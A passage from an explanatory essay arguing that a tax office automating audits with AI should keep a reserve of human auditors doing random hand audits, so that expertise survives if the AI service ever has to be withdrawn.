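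Neither system was an AI agent, and in both cases the failures were obvious to the people who had not been paid. An AI-run service might work well for 20 years before a government wanted to withdraw it, and by then most of the experienced staff would have retired. Suppose the tax office needs three years to train an auditor, and each experienced auditor can train two recruits at a time. The number of auditors can then triple every three years. With 500 left, the office could have 4,500 after six years. With only 50 left, it would need 12 years to reach about 4,000, and with none left, it would have to find teachers elsewhere.

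Kulveit and colleagues point out that people stop investing in a skill once they expect machines to take it over, even before the machines can do so. A student who thinks tax auditing has no future will study something else, and universities will close the course. Indiana and Canada could both rehire people who had done the job recently, but a government that automated at the same time as every other employer might not find anyone qualified.

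The tax office could guard against this by keeping 500 of its 5,000 auditors to do ordinary audits by hand. If each did 40 a year, they would complete 20,000, or 1% of the 2 million that the AI systems carry out. If the office chose those cases by lottery, they could also serve as the random audits that inspectors need. The auditors would need real cases because skills fade without use. In 2013 the American aviation regulator urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often, after finding that pilots were making more errors in manual flying.

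Such a reserve would cost a tenth of the old payroll every year. It would be hardest to defend when the AI systems were working well, because a finance minister looking for savings would see 500 people doing slowly what the office could already do in minutes.
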